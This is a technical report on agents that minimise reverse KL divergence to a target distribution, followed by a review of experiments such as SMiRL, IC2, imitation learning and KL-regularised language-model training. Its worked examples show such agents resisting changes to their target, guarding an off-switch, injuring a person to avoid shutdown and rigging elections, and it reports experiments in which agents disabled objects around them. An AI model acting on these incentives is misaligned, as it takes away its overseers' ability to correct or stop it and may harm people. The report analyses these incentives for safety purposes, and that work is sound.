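Resources are useful to a matching agent if they help keep its outcomes close to the target. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of losing power, the target gives this event a probability of 10^-9, and each backup battery halves the risk. The first battery lowers the divergence by 0.079 nats and the tenth by only 0.00009. The twenty-fourth reduces the risk to below 10^-9 and slightly increases the divergence.

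An agent that maximised log-probability alone would also gain very little from the tenth battery, about 0.0002 nats, but it would always gain something from another. If the reward grew in proportion to the number of batteries, the twenty-fourth would add as much as the first. So the amount of resources a matching agent seeks differs greatly from what an agent with an unlimited reward would seek, but much less from what a maximiser that only wants to avoid a rare failure would seek.

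Repetition again weakens the limit. If the target penalises being without power at each of 1,000 steps, the tenth battery is worth 0.2 nats, and the agent reaches the target's rate only after nearly 30,000 batteries. It would stop sooner if the target also covered resources and made a large stock of batteries improbable.

The agent would not necessarily take resources from people. Thorstad notes that power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is just being better placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent might use it to save whales. Whether the agent harms anyone depends on what its target includes and how much it needs.

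### Preserving the goal

An agent judges a proposed change to its target by its current target. If the designers replace p with p′ and the agent then matches p′ perfectly, the resulting outcomes diverge from the old target by KL(p′||p). The agent's reason to resist the change grows with this divergence. It is zero if the two targets are identical and weak if they differ slightly, but it can grow without limit if the new target allows something the old one made nearly impossible.

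Suppose the target assigns probabilities of 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495 to left, middle and right, independently at each of 1,000 steps. The designers have a 1 per cent chance of changing the target, and the agent can cut this chance to 0.1 per cent for a penalty of 9.2 nats. If the new target would be (0.9, 0.01, 0.09), cutting the chance gains about 3.4 nats, so the agent allows the change. If it would be (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), cutting the chance gains about 14.5 nats, so the agent resists. Designers would want the second kind of change if they found that they had wrongly made the middle almost impossible. The agent therefore resists most when the old target was most mistaken about what to rule out.

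A maximiser also judges a new goal by its old one, but if its rewards are bounded, so is its possible loss at each step. Reverse KL has no such limit. If the old target gives zero probability to something the new one permits, any chance of the change makes the divergence infinite, so an agent that could prevent the change completely would accept any finite divergence to do so.

Hafner and colleagues also allow the agent to learn its target. The agent can then reduce the divergence by changing the target to fit the world as well as by acting on the world. This gives it less reason to keep the original target, but designers may not want an agent that revises its goals whenever they are hard to achieve.

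### Removing threats

For a matching agent, a threat is anything that makes outcomes with a low target probability more likely, including a person who might switch it off. Suppose the agent could entirely remove a 1 per cent risk of shutdown by injuring that person, and the designer has given the injury a target probability of 10^-12, which carries a penalty of 27.6 nats. If shutdown is a single outcome with a target probability of 10^-9, its penalty is only 20.7 nats, so the agent would not injure the person even if shutdown were otherwise certain.

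If the target penalises being off at each of 1,000 steps but the injury only once, removing the risk gains 207 nats. The agent would then injure the person, and the designer would need to give the injury a probability below about 10^-90 to prevent it. The designer could also prevent it by applying the 10^-12 probability at every step while the person remains injured, which would raise the penalty to 27,600 nats. If the target did not cover people at all, the agent would incur no penalty for the injury.

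A maximiser also weighs threats against side effects and ignores any harm that its reward function leaves out. But it has a reason to keep reducing a threat until none remains, while the matching agent stops once the threat occurs at the rate the target gives it. With the 0.05 target, the person at the switch is not a threat to the matching agent.

Removing people can also reduce an agent's options. Thorstad cites an argument by Dmitri Gallow that even an agent that prefers to keep its options open might not want to disempower humanity, because it would then have fewer agents to interact with. Whether this would restrain a matching agent depends on how much probability its target assigns to those interactions.

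### Seeking a niche

Hafner and colleagues expect a matching agent to settle into a niche that depends on its model. The agent sees inputs in proportion to how well its model can learn to explain them, and avoids inputs that its model could never learn to predict. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiments.

An agent could find such a niche by moving to a quiet place or by making its surroundings quieter. The divergence distinguishes between these only by how much each adds to it. People are hard to predict, so an agent with a simple model might avoid them or restrict what they do. Hafner and colleagues recommend flexible models, which give high probability to many sequences of observations and so produce larger niches. An agent whose model gives high probability to ordinary human behaviour would have less reason to suppress it.

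Some targets reward control directly. If the target is a model that infers the agent's actions from its observations, minimising the divergence favours actions with many distinguishable effects. Hafner and colleagues connect this with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what it later observes. The reward is limited by the number of possible actions. An agent with four, for example, can gain at most log 4, or 1.39 nats, per step.

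Even so, the aversion can be enough to make the agent protect itself. An agent that is switched off has no influence, so it may lose up to 1,390 nats over 1,000 steps. Guarding the switch would then gain about 12 nats, more than the 9.2-nat penalty, even though the target doesn't assign a probability to shutdown itself.

### Whether catastrophes have low entropy

If Millidge is right that many feared catastrophes have low entropy, the entropy term should discourage an agent from bringing them about. The argument is strongest when the outcome is a detailed description of the world. Suppose the world has a million independent yes-or-no features and a catastrophe fixes all of them. The agent then loses about 693,000 nats of entropy. If the designer made the target from rewards between 0 and 1, this loss outweighs any possible gain in log-probability unless the temperature is below about 0.0000014.

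But a catastrophe can have high entropy. If the features describe the positions of atoms, nearly all arrangements are disordered and contain no living things. An agent that valued only entropy would prefer a cloud of hot gas to a city. The log-probability term has to rule out the gas, which requires a target that reliably assigns lower probability to bad arrangements than to good ones.

Depending on how outcomes are defined, an agent can also have high entropy over outcomes without making any one world disordered. Suppose outcomes are defined only by the most common material in the universe, and the target gives equal probability to a billion materials. An agent could choose one at random and fill the universe with it. Its outcomes would have the highest possible entropy and zero divergence from the target, but every run would end in the kind of uniform world that Millidge wanted to avoid.

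A broad target can also require control, even when it looks neutral. For example, a target might give two parties an equal chance of winning each election when voters would choose one of them nine times out of ten. If the agent leaves the voters alone, the divergence is 0.37 nats per election. To match the target, it has to change the result in four elections out of ten. Over 30 independent elections it would gain 11 nats, enough to justify an action with a target probability of 10^-4 that gave it control over the results. If the designer had instead given the parties probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent would have had no reason to interfere.

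## Experiments with agents that avoid surprising states

Several research groups have trained agents to avoid improbable states, and some of these agents take control of their surroundings. The best-known method is surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, or SMiRL. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) gave agents no task or score and rewarded them only with the log-probability of each state they reached, under a density the agents had fitted to their past states.

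### How SMiRL works

The agent keeps a record of every state it has visited in the current episode and fits a density p to that record. After each step, it receives the reward log p(s) for the state s it has reached, adds s to the record and refits p. The policy also takes the parameters of p and the number of steps so far as inputs, so the agent can plan for how its actions will change p. It may enter an unfamiliar state if that state leads to a place that will soon become familiar.

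The density can be very simple. In Berseth and colleagues' version of Tetris, the board is 4 cells wide and 10 high, and the density gives each cell its own probability of being full, equal to the fraction of past steps in which a block filled it. If blocks have filled a cell 10 per cent of the time, the penalty is 2.3 nats when the cell is full and 0.1 when it is empty. The total penalty is the sum over all 40 cells.

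After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played without dying and did as well as an agent trained directly on the game's penalty for dying. Agents rewarded for novelty built ever more varied piles of blocks and got worse at the game. The estimated entropy of the board was 5.2 for the SMiRL agent, 17.1 for a random player and 18.6 for an agent rewarded for novelty.

In two scenarios from the video game Doom, SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs. Simulated humanoids learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while boxes hit them. In another game, enemies chased the agent until it found the doors to a safe room, and the doors moved between episodes. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the room. With an added exploration bonus, the agent searched for the doors, accepting more surprise at first in exchange for much less later. Guarding an off-switch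 can also involve accepting more surprise at first to reduce it later.

Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disordered if the agent does nothing. SMiRL made less difference elsewhere. In the Atari game River Raid, for example, the SMiRL agent's states had slightly higher entropy (274.9) than a random player's (269.1).

### A target that follows the agent

SMiRL agents learn their target from experience. Berseth and colleagues contrast this with active inference methods, in which the designer encodes the task as a fixed "global prior". This difference greatly limits what we can conclude from their results about distribution matching.

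The average log-probability penalty is the entropy of the agent's outcomes plus their divergence from p. Because the agent keeps fitting p to its own behaviour, the divergence stays fairly small whatever it does, and most of the penalty is entropy. A SMiRL agent therefore tries to reduce the entropy of its outcomes, whereas a matching agent benefits from higher entropy. If p always fitted perfectly, an agent that minimised reverse KL would have no reason to prefer one behaviour to another.

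A SMiRL agent's penalty for a bad event can also shrink if the event persists. Suppose a Tetris cell has been empty for 100 steps and a block then fills it. The cell's past frequency of being filled is zero, so the published formula gives an infinite penalty, though the software presumably uses some small minimum frequency instead. If the block stays, the penalty is 4.6 nats at the next step and 0.69 nats after 100 steps. In an episode of 500 steps, the lowest frequency above zero is 1 in 500, which gives a penalty of 6.2 nats. A fixed target that assigned the event a probability of 10^-9 would give a penalty of 20.7 nats every time.

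Berseth and colleagues came closest to a fixed target when they put chosen states into the agent's record before the episode began. When the record started with a picture of a Tetris board in a box or checkerboard pattern, the agent built boards that resembled it. A humanoid that was also learning from a walking reward fell less often when its record started with eight recordings of walking. But the agent keeps adding its own states during the episode, so the chosen states make up a shrinking share of the record.

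### Taking control of moving objects

An agent that sees only part of its environment can avoid surprise by not looking, for instance by staying in an empty room. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, tried to prevent this by applying the reward to the agent's beliefs about its whole environment, including the parts out of view. Their method, IC2, trains a model that produces a belief q_t about the hidden state at each step. If q̄ is the average of the beliefs so far in the episode, the reward is:

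−KL(q_t||q̄) = E[log q̄] − E[log q_t]

This is reverse KL, although the target again comes from the agent's own history. Rhinehart and colleagues also tested the first term alone. They called this "niche creation", and it amounts to applying SMiRL to beliefs.

In one test, five particles moved around a room next to an empty one. The agent saw a 5-by-5 patch of a 15-by-15 grid and could permanently stop particles. IC2 agents looked for the particles and stopped them. SMiRL agents, which used only the visible image, often hid in the empty room. Agents rewarded for gaining information found the particles and watched them without interfering.

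The agents also took control of their surroundings in two three-dimensional environments. In a Doom arena, IC2 agents kept turning and shot the monsters that approached. Niche-creation agents shot the monsters they could see and then turned back and forth over the area they had cleared. In a room with a bouncing box, IC2 agents usually froze the box, while agents rewarded for both niche creation and information tended to pin it against a wall. No agent received a reward specifically for stopping or shooting things. These results come from three training runs per method, with 50 test episodes per run.

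The reward formula does not fully explain these results. Suppose an unseen object moves at random between two places. The table shows the average penalty per step once the average belief has settled.

| Behaviour | Belief about the object | IC2 penalty (nats) | Niche-creation penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | Always 50:50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Watches it | Certain, but changing | 0.69 | 0.69 |
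| Stops it | Certain and constant | 0 | 0 |

IC2 penalises changes in belief, so an agent that stays equally ignorant throughout earns as much reward as one that stops the object. Only the niche-creation reward favours stopping the object over hiding from it. In the experiments, however, IC2 agents controlled their environments better. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the extra entropy term made them explore more. The learned model's beliefs about unseen objects may also have fluctuated, which would have penalised hiding.

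Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several such robots in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other. They add that an agent might trap or destroy living things, unless it expected cooperating with them to leave it less uncertain. This resembles the earlier concern that a distribution-matching agent might restrict unpredictable people, and the experiments make that concern more plausible. But stopping a particle took one action and carried no separate penalty, so the results do not show how much an agent would sacrifice for control.

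Later researchers have added surprise minimisation to ordinary rewards, with mixed results. In simulated energy control, *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) reports more consistent energy use when the SMiRL reward had a weight of about 0.12. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compares artificial agents with real mice, which often pause before entering places where a predator might appear. Adding SMiRL did not make the artificial agents more cautious, and the paper attributes this to SMiRL penalising surprise at every transition. The result is hard to interpret because the reward printed in the paper is −log p, which would encourage surprise.

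*Deep Intrinsic Surprise-Regularized Control (DISRC)* (2026) uses surprise to adjust how strongly an agent learns from each experience. Its tests include a maze with lava, but they provide little evidence about aversion to improbable states because DISRC does not use surprise as a log-probability reward.

### Hard and soft targets in a small grid

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) used targets that did not depend on the agent's experience. Their agents started in the top-left corner of a 3-by-3 grid and had four moves to reach the bottom-right corner. At first they did not know what their actions did. They chose actions by expected free energy, whose largest component was the reverse KL from the states they predicted to the target.

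Torresan and colleagues trained four kinds of agents, 10 of each, for 200 episodes. The agents had either a hard target, which put nearly all its probability on one square, or a soft target, which spread it according to distance from that square. The target either stayed the same for the whole episode or changed at each step to give the agent intermediate goals along a path.

With intermediate goals, every hard-target agent reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Soft-target agents with intermediate goals took longer to learn and still failed occasionally. Without intermediate goals, the two kinds of agent performed similarly. Soft-target agents spent 15 per cent of their time in the goal corner and hard-target agents spent 14.2 per cent. An agent can be there only at the last of an episode's five steps, so the maximum is 20 per cent, and they succeeded in about 75 and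 71 per cent of episodes respectively. With 10 agents of each kind, a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

The agents without intermediate goals also scored some failing plans better than successful ones, because they had rarely tried the failing plans. An agent that does not know where a plan leads predicts a spread of states, and the entropy of that spread lowers the reverse KL. Suppose a hard target gives each of the eight squares other than the goal a probability of 10^-3. A plan that the agent knows will succeed passes through three of those squares before reaching the goal, for a total divergence of 20.7 nats. If the agent predicts all nine squares equally at every step of an untried plan, the divergence is 3.9 nats per step, or 15.8 over four steps, so the untried plan scores better.

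The known plan scores better if the target gives each of the other squares a probability below about 10^-7, because the entropy of nine squares is at most 2.2 nats per step. Torresan and colleagues found that softer targets also reduced the problem. They point out that trying unfamiliar plans helps an agent learn. In a dangerous environment, though, the same calculation could lead an agent to choose an untested action over a safe one whose outcome is mildly improbable under the target.

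The study measures success at a task and doesn't test drastic avoidance, because the grid contains no hazard and no way for an agent to protect itself. A hard target for the final corner makes every other square improbable, including those the agent must cross to reach it. All successful plans incur the same penalty, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer one plan to another.

### Ending an episode to stop the penalties

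Experiments on imitation learning show a tendency opposite to self-preservation. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert while a second model, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the expert rather than the agent. A common reward for the agent is log D, which is never positive.

When every step has a negative reward, an agent can improve its score by ending the episode early, because the software usually assigns a reward of zero to everything afterwards. If D is 0.5 throughout, the total reward is −693 nats for an episode of 1,000 steps and −6.9 nats for one of 10 steps. A walking robot can therefore improve its score by falling over, which ends the episode. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) analysed this problem, which one can call termination bias.

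Another common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative and so favours survival. To measure this effect, Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that gave 0.5 for every state and action. With this reward, a simulated hopping robot earned about a third of the expert's score without learning anything from the expert. The same form of reward failed completely with a robot arm that had to finish its task quickly, even with 600 human demonstrations, because the agent collected more reward by delaying.

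AIRL's reward is log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output, and it can be positive or negative. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) identifies AIRL with reverse KL. If the discriminator is perfect, the reward equals log(p/q), where p is the expert's distribution and q is the agent's. Its average over the agent's steps is −KL(q||p), which is never positive. Early in training, the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly end episodes early instead of learning to imitate.

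Berseth and colleagues found that their SMiRL agents also ended episodes early. Doom agents died as soon as possible, which also returned them to a familiar starting state, and Tetris agents quickly stacked pieces into a single tower. The researchers made the Doom agents invulnerable during training and let the Tetris episode continue after a lost game. The agent that played Tetris without dying had therefore trained under rules where losing did not stop further penalties. When every episode had a fixed length, humanoids still learned to fall less on the cliff and pedestal tasks, but the treadmill task became difficult to learn.

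Termination bias comes from how the software scores the end of an episode, not from reverse KL. A target over complete trajectories assigns an early ending its own probability, and therefore its own penalty. In the off-switch example, the agent guarded the switch when the target penalised being off at every step. The agent would press the switch if the target instead penalised being on at every step and gave no penalty for being off.

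Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn a reward r_end for the state that follows the end of an episode, and to count it forever with a discount factor γ:

Value of ending = r(last step) + γ r_end / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the second term is 99 times r_end. If the expert always finishes quickly, the agent learns that ending is good, but if the expert never falls, the discriminator learns to associate ending with the agent, and r_end becomes negative. An r_end of −3 would lower the return from falling by about 297 nats, so the agent would try to stay upright. The remedy can therefore replace an incentive to end the episode with an incentive to prolong it.

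When episode lengths vary, the choice of units also matters, because changing units adds a constant to each step's reward, and the total added then depends on the episode's length. A Gaussian target with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has a log-density of 1.4 at its centre, so an agent there gains from every extra step. In centimetres the log-density is −3.2, so the same agent gains by stopping.

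### Steering around an obstacle

Imitation learning also provides direct evidence of zero-forcing. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes an expert who avoids a tree by steering left half the time and right the other half. The learner's policy is a single bell curve of fixed width over steering directions, so it cannot copy both. Behavioural cloning fits the policy to the expert's actions by maximum likelihood, which minimises forward KL. This places the curve between the two directions, so the learner steers into the tree.

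Suppose the expert's steering forms two bell curves centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the learner's curve has the same width. The forward KL is 11.8 nats for going straight ahead and 24.3 for going left. The reverse KL is 9.1 nats for going straight ahead, because the expert almost never does it, and only 0.69 for going left, so a learner that minimises reverse KL steers to one side.

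Ke and colleagues report this pattern in experiments with single decisions and longer tasks. Their reverse KL method settled on one of the expert's options. Forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure used in other imitation methods, led to unsafe compromises between the options. For tasks like these, zero-forcing looks useful and fairly mild, since the learner just goes around the tree.

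The penalty in such experiments is only an estimate. Ke and colleagues write that reverse KL can impose an "arbitrarily large penalty" for actions improbable under the expert's distribution, but their learner infers that distribution from samples. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) describes the same general technique, which trains a model on samples from both the expert and the learner and can estimate either direction of KL. A few hundred demonstrations would usually include neither an action that the expert takes once in a million times nor one that the expert would never take. The model cannot directly tell these actions apart, so how strongly the learner avoids each depends on how the model generalises.

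### The untested case

None of these experiments gave an agent both a fixed target with a known, very small probability for a bad event and a way to prevent that event that required giving something up. The SMiRL and IC2 agents set their own targets, Torresan and colleagues' grid contained no bad event to prevent, and the imitation learners inferred their targets from examples. None of the agents had a chance to resist being switched off.

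A small grid with an off-switch would be enough for a direct test. The designer could set the target probability of shutdown to 0.05 in some runs and 10^-9 in others, penalise shutdown once or at every step, and add a separate penalty for guarding the switch. With a target probability of 0.05, a one-time penalty for shutdown and no penalty for guarding, an evidence agent should guard the switch and a matching agent should not, as in the earlier example. Each episode would need a fixed length, and the target would need to include the "off" state, or termination bias could hide the difference between the agents.

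## Experiments with language models trained towards a target

Researchers have used reverse KL on a much larger scale to train language models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so the outcomes are texts and the model is itself the outcome distribution. No environment affects the result, so the model can avoid a text its target makes improbable only by writing a different one. These experiments can show how much a model gives up to avoid forbidden outputs. They provide no evidence about self-protection, because the models had no off-switch to guard or surroundings to control.

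### KL-control as distribution matching

Most of this training uses KL-control. The designer starts from a base model, which has already learned from a large body of text, and trains a copy of it, q, to earn a high reward r(y) for the texts it writes. A penalty with weight β keeps the copy close to the base model:

J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q||base)

This looks like reward maximisation with a safeguard, but it is the same as minimising reverse KL to a "tilted" version of the base model:

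p_β(y) = base(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The proof takes three lines:

KL(q||p_β) = E_q[ log q(y) − log base(y) − r(y)/β + log Z ]

= KL(q||base) − E_q[r(y)]/β + log Z

= log Z − J(q)/β

Since log Z is the same for every q, any change to q that raises J lowers the divergence. The identity also holds when the designer has a limited set of models to choose from and none matches p_β. If the base model were uniform, p_β would be the Boltzmann target from the start of this report, with β as the temperature.

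Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley interpreted the identity in Bayesian terms in *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference* (2022). The base model is the prior, the factor exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and p_β is the posterior, which training approximates. Suppose the base model writes two answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the first earns a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. At β = 0.5, the evidence multiplies the second answer's weight by e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to about 0.65 after normalization.

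On this view, choosing a good target and getting the model to match it are separate problems. Trained models often lose much of the base model's variety, and researchers disagree about which problem causes this loss.

Dividing one target probability by another cancels Z. GX-Chen and colleagues use the resulting formula to compare any two answers:

log( p_β(y₁) / p_β(y₂) ) = log( base(y₁) / base(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

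In mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from a verifier, a program that gives valid answers 1 and invalid answers 0. The target adds 1/β nats to the base model's log-probability gap between a valid answer and an invalid one. This multiplies the odds in favour of the valid answer by 2.7 at β = 1, by 22,000 at β = 0.1, and by about 10^434 at β = 0.001. The gap is finite for every positive β, but it grows without limit as β falls towards zero.

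How strict a given β is depends on the base model. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, Marc Dymetman calculates the β for a target in which 90 per cent of answers are valid. The result is 0.23 if 10 per cent of the base model's answers are valid, and about 0.45 if half are. He suggests that designers choose the share of valid answers they want and calculate β from it.

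### The filtered model

Without the KL penalty, a verifier's reward gives a model no reason to keep any variety. A model that always writes the same valid answer scores 1, as does one that writes thousands of different valid answers. Dymetman shows that the penalty breaks this tie, even as its weight shrinks towards zero. The targets p_β then approach the filtered model, which is the base model with its invalid answers removed:

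p*(y) = base(y)/A if y is valid, and 0 otherwise

Here A is the share of the base model's answers that are valid. The filtered model keeps the valid answers in their original proportions. Among all distributions that never produce an invalid answer, it has the lowest KL penalty relative to the base model, which is −log A.

Whether p_β gets close to p* depends on how one measures closeness. One measure is total variation distance, the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose half of the base model's answers are valid. At β = 0.1 the total variation distance between the two is 0.000045. Forward KL has a simple formula:

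KL(p*||p_β) = log( 1 + ((1 − A)/A) exp(−1/β) )

This is also 0.000045 nats, and it shrinks to zero as β falls. But the reverse KL from p_β to p* is infinite at every positive β, because p_β gives some probability to outcomes that have zero probability under p*.

Reverse KL to a filtered target is infinite for any ordinary language model, so the designer cannot train directly towards p* by minimizing it. The designer can instead train towards p_β with a small β, which makes the penalty for invalid answers finite but very large.

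### Five possible answers

What a large finite aversion does to a model's choices follows from comparing two candidates, q and q′. If μ is the share of a candidate's answers that are valid, then:

KL(q||p_β) − KL(q′||p_β) = [ KL(q||base) − KL(q′||base) ] − (μ_q − μ_q′)/β

The bracket measures how much further q has moved from the base model and does not depend on β. The last term measures validity and grows as β falls, so at a small enough β, any advantage in validity outweighs any loss of variety.

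Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers. The base model gives the three valid ones probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the two invalid ones 0.25 each, so the filtered model is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). He compares it with three candidates. The "near copy" follows the filtered model 93 per cent of the time and otherwise gives an invalid answer. The "lopsided" candidate, (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), usually gives the third answer. The last candidate always gives the first answer. Applying the formulas above to his numbers gives the divergences in the table.

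| Candidate | Valid answers | Total variation distance from filtered model | Reverse KL to p_β, β = 0.1 (nats) | Reverse KL to p_β, β = 0.01 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 100% | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Near copy | 93% | 0.07 | 0.45 | 6.75 |
| Lopsided | 98% | 0.54 | 0.73 | 2.53 |
| Always the first answer | 100% | 0.80 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

At β = 0.1, the near copy is the best of the three imperfect candidates. The lopsided candidate overtakes it when β falls below about 0.064, because its five extra percentage points of validity then outweigh its extra 0.78 nats of distance from the base model. At β = 0.01, the order of the three is reversed, and the best is the candidate that has given up two of the three valid answers.

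The filtered model beats all three at both values of β. So a small β does not have to reduce a model's variety, provided that the model can get close enough to the filtered model and training brings it that close.

### A model that cannot reach its target

Dymetman argues that real language models often cannot reproduce the filtered model. A model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time can easily memorise a single valid answer by learning which token comes next at each step. But to reproduce the filtered model, it has to give each possible next token the right probability wherever valid answers diverge. He cites proofs that for some simple verifiers, no model of this kind can do this.

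One experiment tested the idea on a model small enough to calculate everything exactly. The texts are sequences of three tokens, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens are the same. That makes 9 of the 27 possible sequences valid, and the base model produces a valid one about 35 per cent of the time. The base model chooses the last token using both earlier tokens, but the trained model is a bigram model and can use only the middle one.

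| β | Entropy (nats) | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

As β fell, validity rose to nearly 100 per cent and entropy dropped from about 3.1 nats, close to the base model's, to 0.04. The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0 nats. The trained model's total variation distance from the filtered model settled near 0.67, although Dymetman found a bigram model at a distance of 0.37. He repeated the experiment with eight random base models. At β = 0.02 the average distance was 0.70, although 0.36 was achievable.

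However, the bigram model with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model gives valid sequences only 39 per cent of the time, hardly better than the base model. A varied model that is often wrong may still be worth having if invalid answers are merely useless, but most designers would choose the model that writes 000 every time if invalid answers are dangerous.

Some of the lost variety is unavoidable if a bigram model must never produce a forbidden sequence. The model chooses the last token without access to the first, so to be always valid it must pair each middle token with only one first token. It can therefore produce at most three of the nine valid sequences.

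The further collapse from three sequences to one happened for a different reason. Training went past the better solution, which keeps all three sequences, and got stuck at a worse one. The filtered model gives 000, 111 and 222 a combined probability of about 0.51, and 000 alone about 0.33. A model that writes only these three, in the same proportions as the filtered model, has a reverse KL of 0.67 nats to it, while one that always writes 000 has 1.11. Both models write only valid sequences, so reverse KL to p_β is also lower for the model that keeps all three, by the same 0.44 nats at every β.

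Dymetman reports a related failure when the trained model can use both earlier tokens and so could match the filtered model exactly. At small β, it still collapses onto a few answers because the reward for validity changes it too quickly early in training for it to spread out first. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β greatly reduces the collapse. A model may therefore lose variety even when its target is varied and the model could match it.

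### Training on formal proofs

If the extreme charge for invalid answers causes the loss, a divergence with a milder charge should preserve more variety. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tested this with Dymetman as a co-author. They trained models directly towards the filtered model using α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1 and stays finite in between, even when the target contains zeros. If m is the model's share of valid answers, its invalid answers add this much to the divergence:

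(1 − m^α) / ( α(1 − α) )

For a model that gives invalid answers 1 per cent of the time, the penalty for those answers is 0.013 at α = 0.25 and 10 at α = 0.999, and it grows without bound as α approaches 1. The rest of the divergence measures how much the model's proportions among valid answers differ from the filtered model's.

In training, each answer earns a reward of (p*(y)/q(y))^(1−α) − 1. Kruszewski and colleagues cap this reward at 10 because training is otherwise unstable for values of α up to about 0.5. An invalid answer always earns −1. A valid answer that the model writes one-sixteenth as often as the filtered model does would earn 7 at α = 0.25, but only 0.003 at α = 0.999. Low values of α therefore raise the probability of valid answers that the model writes too rarely, while at values near 1 the reward depends almost entirely on whether an answer is valid.

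The task was to prove theorems in Lean, a programming language whose software checks proofs automatically. Kruszewski and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. They measured accuracy as the chance that a single attempt succeeds (pass@1), and coverage as the share of theorems with at least one valid proof in 256 attempts (pass@256). They also measured the entropy of the premises, the earlier results that the proofs rely on. For comparison, they used GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for language models.

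| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Premise entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |

GRPO without a penalty made single attempts much more reliable, but the trained model solved 162 of the 200 theorems in 256 attempts, compared with 173 for the base model. On one theorem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined closely, all 16 proofs the model sampled were identical. Training at α = 0.25 raised the number solved to 177, with a smaller gain in accuracy. At α = 0.9 the model solved 172, one fewer than the base model, and its accuracy was nearly 12 percentage points higher.

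Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL. Their main comparison doesn't establish this on its own, because plain GRPO ran with β = 0, so it maximised reward and had no tilted target to match. With a penalty of β = 0.1, GRPO solved 174 theorems, three fewer than the model trained at α = 0.25. They also tested only one base model on one kind of task.

### Whether the target is to blame

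GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction of KL matters less than the shape of the target. They think training often produces a narrow model because the designer specified a narrow target, which even a perfect optimiser would reproduce. The formula for comparing two answers shows several ways this can happen.

A small β can turn a slight difference in reward between two answers into a large difference in their probabilities under the target. If the rewards are equal, the target keeps the base model's ratio between the two answers, whatever the value of β. A valid answer that the base model writes a thousand times less often than another is still a thousand times rarer in the target.

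If rewards and base probabilities both differ, which answer the target favours depends on β. In one simulation, the first option has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the base model, and the second has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally probable in the target when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The trained model switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

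Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards and leaves the divergence alone. The designer sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as an anchor, z, the good answer that the base model finds most probable. Every good answer y then gets this reward:

R(z) + β( log base(z) − log base(y) )

In the target, the bonus exactly cancels the differences in probability that the base model assigns to good answers, because base(y) exp(reward/β) equals base(z) exp(R(z)/β) for every good answer y. The bonus can be very small. If the base model produces one good answer 100 times as often as another, the bonus for the rarer one is 0.46 at β = 0.1 and 0.0046 at β = 0.001.

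Making all good answers equally probable can be undesirable. If a verifier accepts texts of any length, Z may be infinite, as in the earlier paperclip example. A length limit makes the target well defined, but strangely worded or padded answers may still greatly outnumber ordinary ones, and MARA removes the base model's bias toward ordinary language among answers above the threshold.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on three tasks. In the simplest, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, had to write 1 or 2, and either answer earned the full reward. They trained it with a range of penalty weights and random seeds. With ordinary KL-control, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. With MARA, many runs learned to write both about equally often, and their answers were as reliably correct as those from ordinary KL-control.

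The remedy worked, but the shape of the target only partly explains the original collapse. If the base model wrote 1 twice as often as 2, the target would have the same two-to-one ratio at every β, and a model that matched it would write 2 a third of the time. Unless the base model almost never wrote 2, something besides the target must have eliminated it.

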